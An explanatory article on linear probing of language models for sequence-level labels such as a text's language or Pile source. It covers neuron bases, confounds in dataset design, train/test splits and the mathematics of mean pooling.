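# Linear probing of sequence-level properties such as language and dataset source

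## What a sequence-level probe is and what it is for

A sequence-level probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label for a whole text from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the text. The label could be the text's language or the corpus it came from. To build a probe, a researcher runs a language model on many labelled texts, averages the activations over each text, and fits a linear classifier to the averages. If the classifier correctly labels texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the label that a linear rule can extract.

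Probing belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. A model's designers choose its architecture and training data but not what its internal numbers will represent, and probing is a way to start finding that out with little compute.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

The language models discussed here are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An activation is any number the network computes internally.

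Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "bat" can come to reflect an earlier "baseball". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running sum is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

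$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer $i$. Every later layer takes its input from this sum.

The MLP multiplies its (normalised) input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector, just after the nonlinear function is applied. Some authors call any coordinate of any activation vector a neuron. The narrower usage comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the main source for the method.

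*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into all the matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with completely different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to mean anything in particular.

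The same trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A simple version of this function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1), so the result depends on the choice of axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Single units in a privileged basis are more likely to have a meaning of their own, but this isn't guaranteed.

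Two studies give some direct evidence for this. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual neurons detected compound words such as "social security" better than the best directions in a randomly chosen basis did. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that reproduces its subject-verb agreement. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, which comes after the second matrix.

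The argument about the residual stream holds less well in practice. In a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. They ruled out two other explanations and provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models trained with rotations that removed the effect from the stream performed just as well, so the effect looks like a by-product. It doesn't hurt a probe that may use every dimension, since the probe can learn whatever direction it needs, but the basis matters when a researcher wants to identify a single unit.

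### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, a property of the input that most people would recognise. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer of a small model that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since one feature's presence looks a little like another's. This does little harm when features never occur together, so superposition suits short phrases well. For example, no token completes both "social security" and "prime factors". Being in French, however, holds for nearly every token of a text, alongside whatever else the text contains,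 and Gurnee and colleagues guessed that avoiding interference there might justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about how common polysemanticity is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a related model have either a single computational role or one that far outweighs the rest. inneratom-ai (2026) disagreed in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict almost as well as the full model. Within a model family,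 larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These studies do not all measure the same thing, and the difference matters for probing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) measured what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in the paper promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer. Its output is consistent even though it activates in unrelated contexts. A probe uses only activations, so this polysemanticity on the input side can cause it to make errors even when the outputs are clean.

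### The probe itself

A linear probe takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight per dimension and $b$ is a constant. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. Suppose a probe for French uses two neurons with weights 3 and −1 and a constant of −1. A text that gives activations of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 2.4 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.3, which means a probability of about 79% that the text is French. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The language model stays exactly as it was.

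Researchers use a simple classifier because a powerful one could learn to compute the label itself. Gurnee and colleagues imagine using all of GPT-3 as a "probe" on raw token vectors. It would detect almost any property, but its success would reveal nothing about the model under study. A linear probe can do much less computation of its own, but it can still do some. For example, if a network represents "red" and "triangle" as separate directions, a linear probe can add them and appear to discover a "red triangle" feature. Researchers can restrict the probe further by using a k-sparse probe, which may use at most $k$ dimensions. A probe without that limit is called a dense probe.

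A sequence-level probe predicts a label that describes a whole text, such as is_french. A token-level label, such as the tense of a verb, applies to one position, so the probe's input is the activation vector at that position. A sequence-level label has no such position, so the researcher has to combine hundreds of vectors into one, usually by averaging them. Averaging loses some detail, since a neuron that fires on every French word and a neuron that fires only on French nouns can both have a high average.

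People use these probes for three main purposes:

- To ask whether a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, and at which layers.
- To compare layers, or whole models, by running the same test on the same texts.
- To locate neurons. A 1-sparse probe that works well has found a single neuron that separates the two classes of text.

Work from 2026 offers ways to pick neurons by reading descriptions of them, without labelled data, but so far labels still help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons this way to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

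### Where the method came from

Linear probes began with image models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They trained the probes to predict the same classes as the network, but noted that probes could be trained to predict any other label.

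Language researchers took up that suggestion, at first with single vectors that summarise a sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended earlier studies into a set of ten tasks, including predicting a sentence's length, the depth of its grammatical tree and the tense of its main verb. One baseline, which averaged ready-made vectors for the sentence's words, did surprisingly well on tense because most sentences stick to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense. Averaging preserves properties that run through most of a text, and language is among the most consistent of these.

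Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, trained linear classifiers to identify a sentence's language from the averaged states of multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages. They wanted to know how far the model represents meaning independently of language, so a successful probe counted as evidence against that independence. In their 2020 follow-up, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, the probe reached 96.0% accuracy over 73 languages, compared with 91.8% for FastText, a dedicated language identifier retrained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes for more than 100 features, and averaged activations for the natural language, programming language and dataset source features.

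### The running example: detecting French

One simple case from that study uses proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. The label, is_french, is true for about one text in nine. The models are seven members of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them.

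| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

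The models have 146 layers in total, so even one probe per layer means 146 probes for French alone. The models are small by 2026 standards, so the experiment needs little compute, but it is unclear how well the details carry over to the largest systems.

### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose the probe for French scores well at some layer of Pythia 1B. Saying that the model "has a French detector" would combine three claims that each need different evidence.

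The weakest claim is that the label is decodable. For language this is almost inevitable, because French and Greek texts use different tokens, and any vector that preserves a rough record of the tokens will separate them. Alain and Bengio stress that a layer cannot add information about the input, only put existing information into a more convenient form. Even an untrained network may do that by accident. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, their probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% on features of layers with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing is one of several methods that can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

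A stronger claim is that particular neurons carry the label. Decodability does not imply it. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether a factual statement was false, probes with few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept climbing until the probe used about 1,024 of them, when it reached 90% at the best layer. The label was decodable, but no handful of neurons carried it. (They suspected that the probe had picked up the model's response to an unexpected ending, and not falsehood as such.)

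The strongest claim is that the model uses those neurons to make its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their gender or occupation. When they ablated the neurons, which means fixing their activations at a constant value, the model hardly got worse at classifying people by those facts. Perhaps an earlier layer had already computed the fact and the neurons merely responded to it, or perhaps other neurons did the same job. Probing cannot distinguish these cases from one in which the neuron is essential, because it only observes activations without changing them. For French, the corresponding test is to ablate the neuron and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token of French text, and whether its predictions in the other eight languages also get worse.

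## Choosing the texts and labels

What a good probe score means depends largely on the choice of texts, because a probe learns whatever separates the texts with a label from those without it. If every French text in the data is a speech and every other text is an email, a probe for French may learn to detect speeches instead and score just as well.

### The datasets in the worked case

Gurnee and colleagues took the texts for their sequence-level probes from The Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text. EleutherAI assembled it from 22 sources and later trained the Pythia models on it. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile* how they gathered and cleaned each source.

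| Label | Sequences | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 28,084 | Nine languages of Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament |
| Dataset source | 8,413 | GitHub, PubMed Abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, FreeLaw, Hacker News, arXiv, Enron emails, USPTO |
| Programming language | 5,397 | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML |

Every sequence is 512 tokens long. The study turned each nine-way label into nine yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French, an approach called one-versus-rest. On average, about 11% of the texts in a task are positive, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right about 89% of the time.

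Most of these labels come with the datasets. Europarl records the language of each document, and The Pile records which subset each text belongs to. For the GitHub files, a program identified the programming language, and only files it classified with more than 90% confidence were kept. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably removes hard cases too. A file that mixes HTML and JavaScript is likely to fall below the threshold, so the probe's score measures its performance on clear-cut files.

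The average Europarl document is about 27,000 tokens long with GPT-2's tokenizer, based on the figures in Gao and colleagues, so a 512-token window covers less than 2% of it. Gurnee and colleagues took one window from a random position in each document. Taking the first 512 tokens would be simpler, but the opening of a document may reveal the speaker's country. When EleutherAI cleaned Europarl, it deleted the tags that introduce each speaker but kept the names, so a tag for a Dutch speaker became just "Pronk". These names can appear anywhere in a document, so a random window can still contain clues.

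Source code has a similar problem, since many files open with a licence or copyright notice in plain English. Including these tokens in the average would dilute the signal from the code, and could mislead the probe if one licence is especially popular among, say, Go programmers. The authors left the first 50 tokens of each sequence out of the average. They describe this as very coarse, and it does little for HTML and XML, which can contain plain text throughout. Probes for those two languages had the lowest accuracy.

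The paper also warns that all the Europarl texts are similar in style and topic, so its probes could be detecting a style or a topic instead of a language. A style that all nine languages share can't help a probe tell French from German, but a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would score just as well as one that responds to any French, because the data contains no other kind of French. To tell these two neurons apart, the researcher has to add French novels, emails or web pages, along with similar texts in the other languages.

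### Negative examples

The choice of negatives affects which neurons can be mistaken for the one a probe is meant to find. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the negatives are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will separate the classes well. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will also work, because very few random tokens refer to people who aren't politicians.

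The same thing happens with French. Suppose the positive examples are French parliamentary speeches.

| Negative examples | What the probe could be detecting instead of French |
|---|---|
| Greek parliamentary speeches | The Latin alphabet |
| English parliamentary speeches | Any language other than English |
| English web pages | Any language other than English, or parliamentary speech |
| Speeches in the eight other languages | French parliamentary speech |

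The worked case uses the design in the last row, which is by far the strongest of the four. Italian, Spanish and Portuguese are close relatives of French, so a neuron for Romance languages in general would produce many false alarms. But the test doesn't cover languages outside the nine, so a neuron that responded to both French and Catalan would look like a French-only neuron.

For some of their token-level probes, Gurnee and colleagues chose negatives similar to the target. To find neurons for a compound such as "social security", they used 2,000 sequences that end in the whole phrase, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by something else. For numerators in mathematical formulas, half the negatives were denominators and half were random tokens. Mixing the two makes sense because near misses test whether the probe can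 make the fine distinction, while random examples test whether it gives false positives on other tokens.

Random negatives are poor at exposing rare mistakes, however. One neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed positives and false alarms lower it.) But titles made up less than half of everything that activated the neuron. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they had hardly affected the score. The equivalent check for a French neuron is to run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and see what else activates the neuron.

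### When language and corpus coincide

A confound is a feature that varies with the label and lets a probe succeed without detecting the intended property. The corpus a text comes from is a common confound. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012) warned that language identification programs sometimes detect a text's subject area, especially when subject and language are strongly correlated in both the training and test texts.

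The extreme case is easy to work through. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 French parliamentary speeches and 1,000 English emails. Let $L$ be 1 for French and −1 for English, and let $C$ be 1 for a speech and −1 for an email. Suppose also that the activations contain a clean signal for each, so that the probe's score is

$$s = aL + bC$$

and a positive score means "French". In this data $L$ and $C$ are equal for every text, so $s = (a+b)L$. Only the sum of the two weights matters. A probe that detects language, a probe that detects the corpus and a probe that mixes them equally give the same score on all 2,000 texts.

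Accuracy can't distinguish these probes, because the two labels match on every text. A probe that gets 1,960 of 2,000 texts right has 98% accuracy at detecting French and 98% accuracy at detecting speeches. The F1 score has the same problem. Collecting more texts from the two corpora or holding some back for testing doesn't help.

Crossed texts help. If the researcher adds 100 English speeches and 100 French emails, these new texts have $C = -L$, so their score is $s = (a-b)L$.

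| Probe | Weights $(a, b)$ | Original 2,000 texts | Crossed 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects language | (1, 0) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Detects corpus | (0, 1) | 100% correct | 0% correct |
| Mixes both | (½, ½) | 100% correct | Score of 0, no decision |

The mixed probe is likely in practice because training usually penalises large weights, and the standard penalty, on squared weights, is lowest when two identical signals get equal weight. Researchers sometimes use such mixing on purpose. One test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) starts from a linear probe that has learned both a person's profession, as intended, and their gender.

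Crossed texts in the test set show whether a probe relies on the corpus, and including them in the training set helps to prevent this. Their share of the test set also determines how accurate a probe can be if it detects only the corpus. If 10% of the test texts are crossed, such a probe is right on 90% of texts, so a probe with 97% accuracy must be using something else as well.

In real data, the label often coincides with the corpus a text came from. Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*, built a classifier for European and Brazilian Portuguese. Their political texts came from the European Parliament for one variety and the Brazilian Senate for the other, so within that domain the label and the corpus coincide completely. They therefore gathered texts from six domains, including news, law and literature. To choose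 their training settings, they trained on one domain at a time and tested on the other five.

They also tested the classifiers on a benchmark that contains the same texts in both varieties. A classifier that relies on names or subject matter gives both versions of a text the same label, so it gets about half of them wrong. Their simpler classifier, which counts short runs of words or characters, had an F1 score of 46.95%. Replacing some of the names and other words in the training texts with placeholders such as LOCATION raised the score by about 13 points. So even six domains weren't enough on their own, because names still differed between the varieties within each domain.

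Other studies also vary the corpus. *What's in a Domain?* (2018) trained language identifiers for 97 languages on texts from five domains and tested them on seven separate collections, including Europarl. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained language probes on machine-translated image captions and tested them on a different caption collection, so that quirks of one corpus couldn't inflate the result.

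### Confounds for language

Using a single multilingual corpus, as Gurnee and colleagues did, prevents a probe from identifying a text's language by its corpus, but several other clues remain. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) name script, tokenisation and subject area as factors that researchers may confuse with language when they look for it in activations.

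Script matters most for Greek, the only one of the nine languages with its own alphabet, because a probe for Greek can succeed by detecting Greek letters. Comparing languages that share a script avoids this problem, and the Europarl data already allows such a comparison for French. Another solution is to convert all texts to one alphabet first.

Differences in tokenisation are less visible. A tokenizer built mainly on English splits other languages into more, shorter pieces. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-2's tokenizer needs 0.39 tokens per byte for Europarl but 0.24 for OpenWebText2, a collection of mostly English web pages. A neuron that responds to word fragments would separate English from most other languages. It would be much worse at separating French from Spanish, so when the label is French, negatives that the tokenizer splits about as finely are a good safeguard. The researcher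 can also check how well tokens per byte alone predicts the label.

Parallel translations control for topic. Europarl contains the same debates in many languages, so a researcher can use the same debates, or even the same speeches, for every class, which keeps the subject matter and speakers' names identical. Random sampling balances topics and names only on average. Dates can also differ between classes, because the corpus covers 1996 to 2012 and some languages were added partway through. This should matter little for the nine languages in the worked case, which were all official languages of the European Union before 1996.

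However, parallel texts are mostly translations, and translated language differs subtly from original writing. If the French texts are translations and the English ones are originals, a probe may detect translation rather than language. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) studied how well a classifier can distinguish translations from originals, and how much of its success comes from other clues. They took 42,000 German paragraphs from Europarl, half originally German and half translated from Spanish. The language model BERT, fine-tuned for the task, told them apart with 92% accuracy. But earlier work had shown that it partly relied on place names, since the translations mention Spanish places and the originals mention German ones.

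To see how far subject matter alone could go, the authors had a program sort the paragraphs into topics without access to the labels. They then gave every paragraph in a topic the label that was most common there. The share of correct labels is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\max\big(O_t,\,T_t\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of paragraphs, and $O_t$ and $T_t$ are the numbers of originals and translations in topic $t$. With two topics of 100 paragraphs, one holding 70 originals and the other 60 translations, it would be (70 + 60)/200 = 0.65. On the real data it reached 0.62. Borah and colleagues call this the topic floor and recommend it as the baseline to beat, in place of the 0.5 that guessing would give.

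The topic floor of 0.62 is an upper limit on what subject matter explains, because some of the topics may reflect real traces of translation. The floor would also reach 1 if every paragraph had its own topic. It suits classes that share a vocabulary, such as varieties of Portuguese, but it can't be applied directly to French and German, because a program that sorts texts by their words would separate the two languages.

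Replacing the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders reduced accuracy only from 92% to 89%, which suggests that names contributed little to the classifier's success. The drop probably understates their effect, since the best available name recogniser had an F1 score of only 0.52 on German Europarl text and missed many names. Replacing every word with its part of speech removes both names and topic, yet a classifier still reached 78% accuracy. Translation therefore leaves traces in grammar that a probe could pick up.

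A researcher who wants to avoid translations can use the original Europarl files, which, unlike the Pile's version, have speaker tags that often record the language of the speech. Borah and colleagues also used only debates from before 2004, because later translations may have passed through a third language. But choosing only original speeches brings back the differences in topic and names, since French speakers talk more about France. Because parallel texts and original speeches each remove a confound that the other leaves in, it makes sense to test the probe on both.

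### Confounds for dataset source

Confounds are harder to define for dataset source. Court opinions are about law, so a probe that detects legal language is arguably working as intended. Other differences between sources come from how EleutherAI prepared the files. The lengths below are averages for whole documents, calculated from the figures in Gao and colleagues.

| Subset | Mean length in GPT-2 tokens | Tokens per byte | Content and layout |
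|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 16,860 | 0.35 | Research papers, converted from LaTeX to Markdown |
| FreeLaw | 4,040 | 0.26 | US court opinions |
| GitHub | 2,370 | 0.44 | Source code |
| Hacker News | 1,320 | 0.26 | Title, link and author first, dashes between comments |
| USPTO | 880 | 0.21 | Background sections of US patents |
| Stack Exchange | 760 | 0.34 | "Q:" before each question, "A:" before each answer |
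| Enron emails | 570 | 0.31 | Bodies of emails |
| PubMed Abstracts | 290 | 0.22 | Title, then abstract |
| Wikipedia | 270 | 0.24 | Title, blank line, then article |

Length would be a strong clue if the probe were given whole documents, because an average arXiv paper is almost 60 times as long as an average PubMed abstract. Gurnee and colleagues removed this clue by matching lengths. Their published token counts work out at exactly 511 usable tokens per sequence in all three collections. But the average PubMed abstract is shorter than 512 tokens, so full windows can come only from unusually long abstracts or from several texts joined together. Windows with the same number of tokens can also hold different amounts of text. At the rates in the table, 512 tokens cover about 2,400 bytes of a patent but only 1,200 bytes of code.

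Boilerplate and format are harder to remove. A probe can identify Stack Exchange by the "Q:" and "A:" markers, which EleutherAI's script added. Sampling random windows of text avoids most titles and headers, but the markers and dashes also appear mid-document. A researcher can delete these strings and convert everything to plain text. If the probe's score then drops sharply, the probe was mostly detecting the layout.

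The Hacker News texts begin in 2006, while the patents go back to 1976, so a mention of recent technology is also a clue to the source. Sampling both from the same years mostly removes this clue, provided enough texts remain.

When the label is the corpus itself, one option for testing a probe on another corpus is to collect the same kind of text independently, such as patents from another English-language patent office. If the probe still labels these patents "USPTO", it has learned something about patents in general. Otherwise, it has learned something specific to The Pile's copy. It is harder to determine what separates corpora of ordinary web pages, which differ less clearly in the kind of text they contain.

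### Splitting the texts

A probe needs at least a training set of texts to fit its weights and a test set to score it. The simplest rule is that no document should appear in both. Two windows from the same debate share speakers, subject and style, so a probe trained on one can score well on the other by memorizing these shared features. Gurnee and colleagues took one window per Europarl document, so even a random split never puts text from the same document in both sets.

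Splitting by document is sometimes not enough. Files from one GitHub project often share authors and licence notices, so all of a project's files should go on the same side of the train/test split, as should the different language versions of a debate. Copies of a document can also end up on both sides. Gao and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in only two of the 22 subsets, neither of them among the nine above, and warn that documents may recur across The Pile's own splits.

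A third set, for validation, is useful when the researcher must make choices such as which layer to probe. Gurnee and colleagues summarised each model by its best test score over all layers. The best of 32 scores is partly luck, so this figure is slightly too high. This bias should be small for language, which has over 28,000 sequences, and larger for dataset source, which has only about 935 per class on average. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on a validation set and then scoring only that layer on the test set.

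The language model may have trained on some of the texts used for probing. The source and programming-language texts come from The Pile's test split, which EleutherAI kept out of the training data. The Europarl texts can't all come from that split, because it holds only 0.1% of the data. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) counts 69,814 Europarl documents in total, so the split contains only a hundred or so of them. The Pythia models must have trained on most of the others. This gives no obvious advantage to any one language, but new texts would be a cleaner test.

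Even a careful split within one corpus can't show whether a probe depends on that corpus. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016) found that classifiers for translated text were very accurate on the corpus they were trained on, but only 60% to 61% accurate when trained on Europarl and tested on Hansard, the record of another parliament, or the other way round. Guessing gives 50%. Language is a much more robust label. In *From N-grams to Pre-trained Multilingual Models For Language Identification* (2024), changing the corpus reduced performance by only about 4% to 5% in one direction. Performance improved in the other direction, perhaps because the second corpus was larger and had a wider vocabulary, so it is worth testing both ways.

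## Turning a sequence of activations into one vector

At each layer, a 512-token speech produces 512 activation vectors, which pooling reduces to one. Mean pooling, the usual method for properties such as language, takes the average

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. One layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so averaging turns about 4.2 million numbers per speech into 8,192. This also saves a lot of storage. At four bytes per number, the averages for all 28,084 Europarl sequences take up about 0.9 GB per layer, compared with about 470 GB for the full activations.

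### Averaging vectors is the same as averaging scores

A linear probe gives the average vector exactly the score that one would get by scoring every token separately and averaging the results:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

The two sides are equal because multiplying by $w$ and adding up can happen in either order, and the average of $T$ copies of $b$ is $b$. For example, if a text has three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and −1, its average vector scores 1. A probe for French therefore gives a text the average of the scores it would give the individual tokens, even though it receives only one vector per text. A researcher can apply the trained probe to single tokens to see which ones contributed most.

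The score therefore depends on how much of a text has the property. For example, a debate that is half French and half English should score about halfway between the two languages, close to the point where the probe's prediction switches. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested this dependence with probes for environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with a varying number of sentences on the topic, then measured how well the probe's score tracked that number. With mean pooling, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 across twelve combinations of model and topic, where 1 would mean that the score always rises with the number. With whichever pooling method had worked best on single sentences, it was between 0.61 and 0.89.

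The equality holds for scores but not after a nonlinear function is applied. Suppose two tokens score 4 and −2. Their average score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, but the average of their probabilities (98% and 12%) is 55%. Similarly, a researcher has to average a neuron's activations after the nonlinear function, not before. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, inputs of 1 and −1 give activations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while averaging the inputs first gives 0.

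### Weak evidence adds up

Averaging over tokens can turn a signal that is nearly useless on one token into a reliable one. Suppose a neuron's activation is only 0.2 standard deviations higher on French tokens than on other tokens, and is normally distributed around each mean. A threshold halfway between the two means is only 0.1 standard deviations from each, so a classifier that looks at one token is wrong 46% of the time, barely better than guessing.

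If the tokens vary independently, averaging $T$ of them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. For 512 tokens, that leaves 0.044 of the original. The threshold is then about 2.3 of these smaller standard deviations from each class mean, and the error falls to about 1.2%.

Real tokens aren't independent, because tokens from one speech share a topic, a speaker and a style. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as precise as the average of

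$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. Even a tiny correlation makes a large difference:

| Tokens averaged | Correlation between tokens | Effective number of tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 46% |
| 512 | 0 | 512 | 1.2% |
| 512 | 0.01 | 84 | 18% |
| No limit | 0.01 | 100 | 16% |

The last row shows that longer texts stop helping. The effective number of tokens can't exceed $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.01 the error stays above about 16% however long the text is. The remaining error comes from noise shared across the whole text. A probe that uses several neurons can cancel some of this noise, for example by subtracting a neuron that varies with the topic but not with the language.

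*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical result that bounds how far a small change to the input can move the pooled vector. Apart from factors common to all methods, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the average, constant for the last token's vector, and proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ for the sum. These are worst-case limits for a model with a single layer, so they don't predict a probe's accuracy. They do show that averaging, which makes the pooled vector more stable, also smooths away small differences that matter.

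### At the input, the average is a count of tokens

Before the first layer, a token's vector (its embedding) depends only on which token it is. If token $v$ has the embedding $e_v$ and occurs $c_v$ times in the text, a probe on the average computes

$$w \cdot \bar{h} + b = \sum_{v} \frac{c_v}{T}\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $w \cdot e_v$ is a fixed weight for each token, so the probe multiplies each token's frequency by its weight and adds up the results. This makes it a bag-of-tokens classifier, and shuffling the tokens would not change its answer. A probe for French might give "les" a weight of 4 and "de", which is also common in Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch, a weight of 1. If 5% of a text's tokens are "les" and 8% are "de", they add 0.20 and 0.08 to the score.

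The only restriction is that the probe can't choose the weights freely. In Pythia 1B, the 2,048 numbers in $w$ determine the weights of about 50,000 tokens. Some other models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's embedding, but this changes little because the average of these vectors is the same for all texts of the same length.

The neurons in Pythia's layer 0 have the same limitation. Each Pythia layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. Although its neurons are nonlinear, each has a fixed activation for each token in the vocabulary, so its average over a text is again a weighted count of tokens. In models that run attention before the MLP, the first layer's neurons can also reflect earlier tokens.

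A good score at these points is therefore not evidence of how the model processes context. This matters for any study that compares layers. For instance, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) averages over tokens at every layer, including the embeddings, to study how models represent colour descriptions in different languages. The averages at the embeddings depend only on which tokens the descriptions contain. For French, token counts alone are likely to work very well, so a probe on a later layer can do little better.

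### What averaging loses

In a hypothetical layer, one neuron has an activation of 0.5 on every French token. Another has an activation of 2.5 on French nouns, which make up a fifth of the tokens, and 0 on everything else. Both neurons average 0.5 on French text (for the second, 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5) and 0 on the other eight languages.

The second neuron's average varies a little because some texts contain more nouns than others. If each token has an independent 20% chance of being a noun, the standard deviation over 512 tokens is only about 0.04. A threshold of 0.25 is more than five standard deviations below the French average, so both neurons separate the languages almost perfectly. A researcher can't distinguish a neuron for is_french from one for is_french_noun with a sequence-level probe, and has to look at the activations on individual tokens instead.

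The average also discards the order of the vectors. A document with a French half followed by an English half has nearly the same average as one with the halves swapped. In later layers, the average still carries some information about token order, because attention lets each token's vector reflect the tokens before it.

Finally, averaging weakens signals that occur in only a small part of a text. If 10 of 1,000 tokens carry a signal, the average contains it at a hundredth of its strength. Suppose the signal raises a neuron's activation by 5 standard deviations on those 10 tokens, and the tokens vary independently. The average then rises by 0.05, but its own standard deviation is about 0.03, so a threshold halfway between the two class means misclassifies about 21% of texts. Using the highest activation instead, with a threshold 5 standard deviations above the normal level, misclassifies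 at most about 0.1% of the texts in either class.

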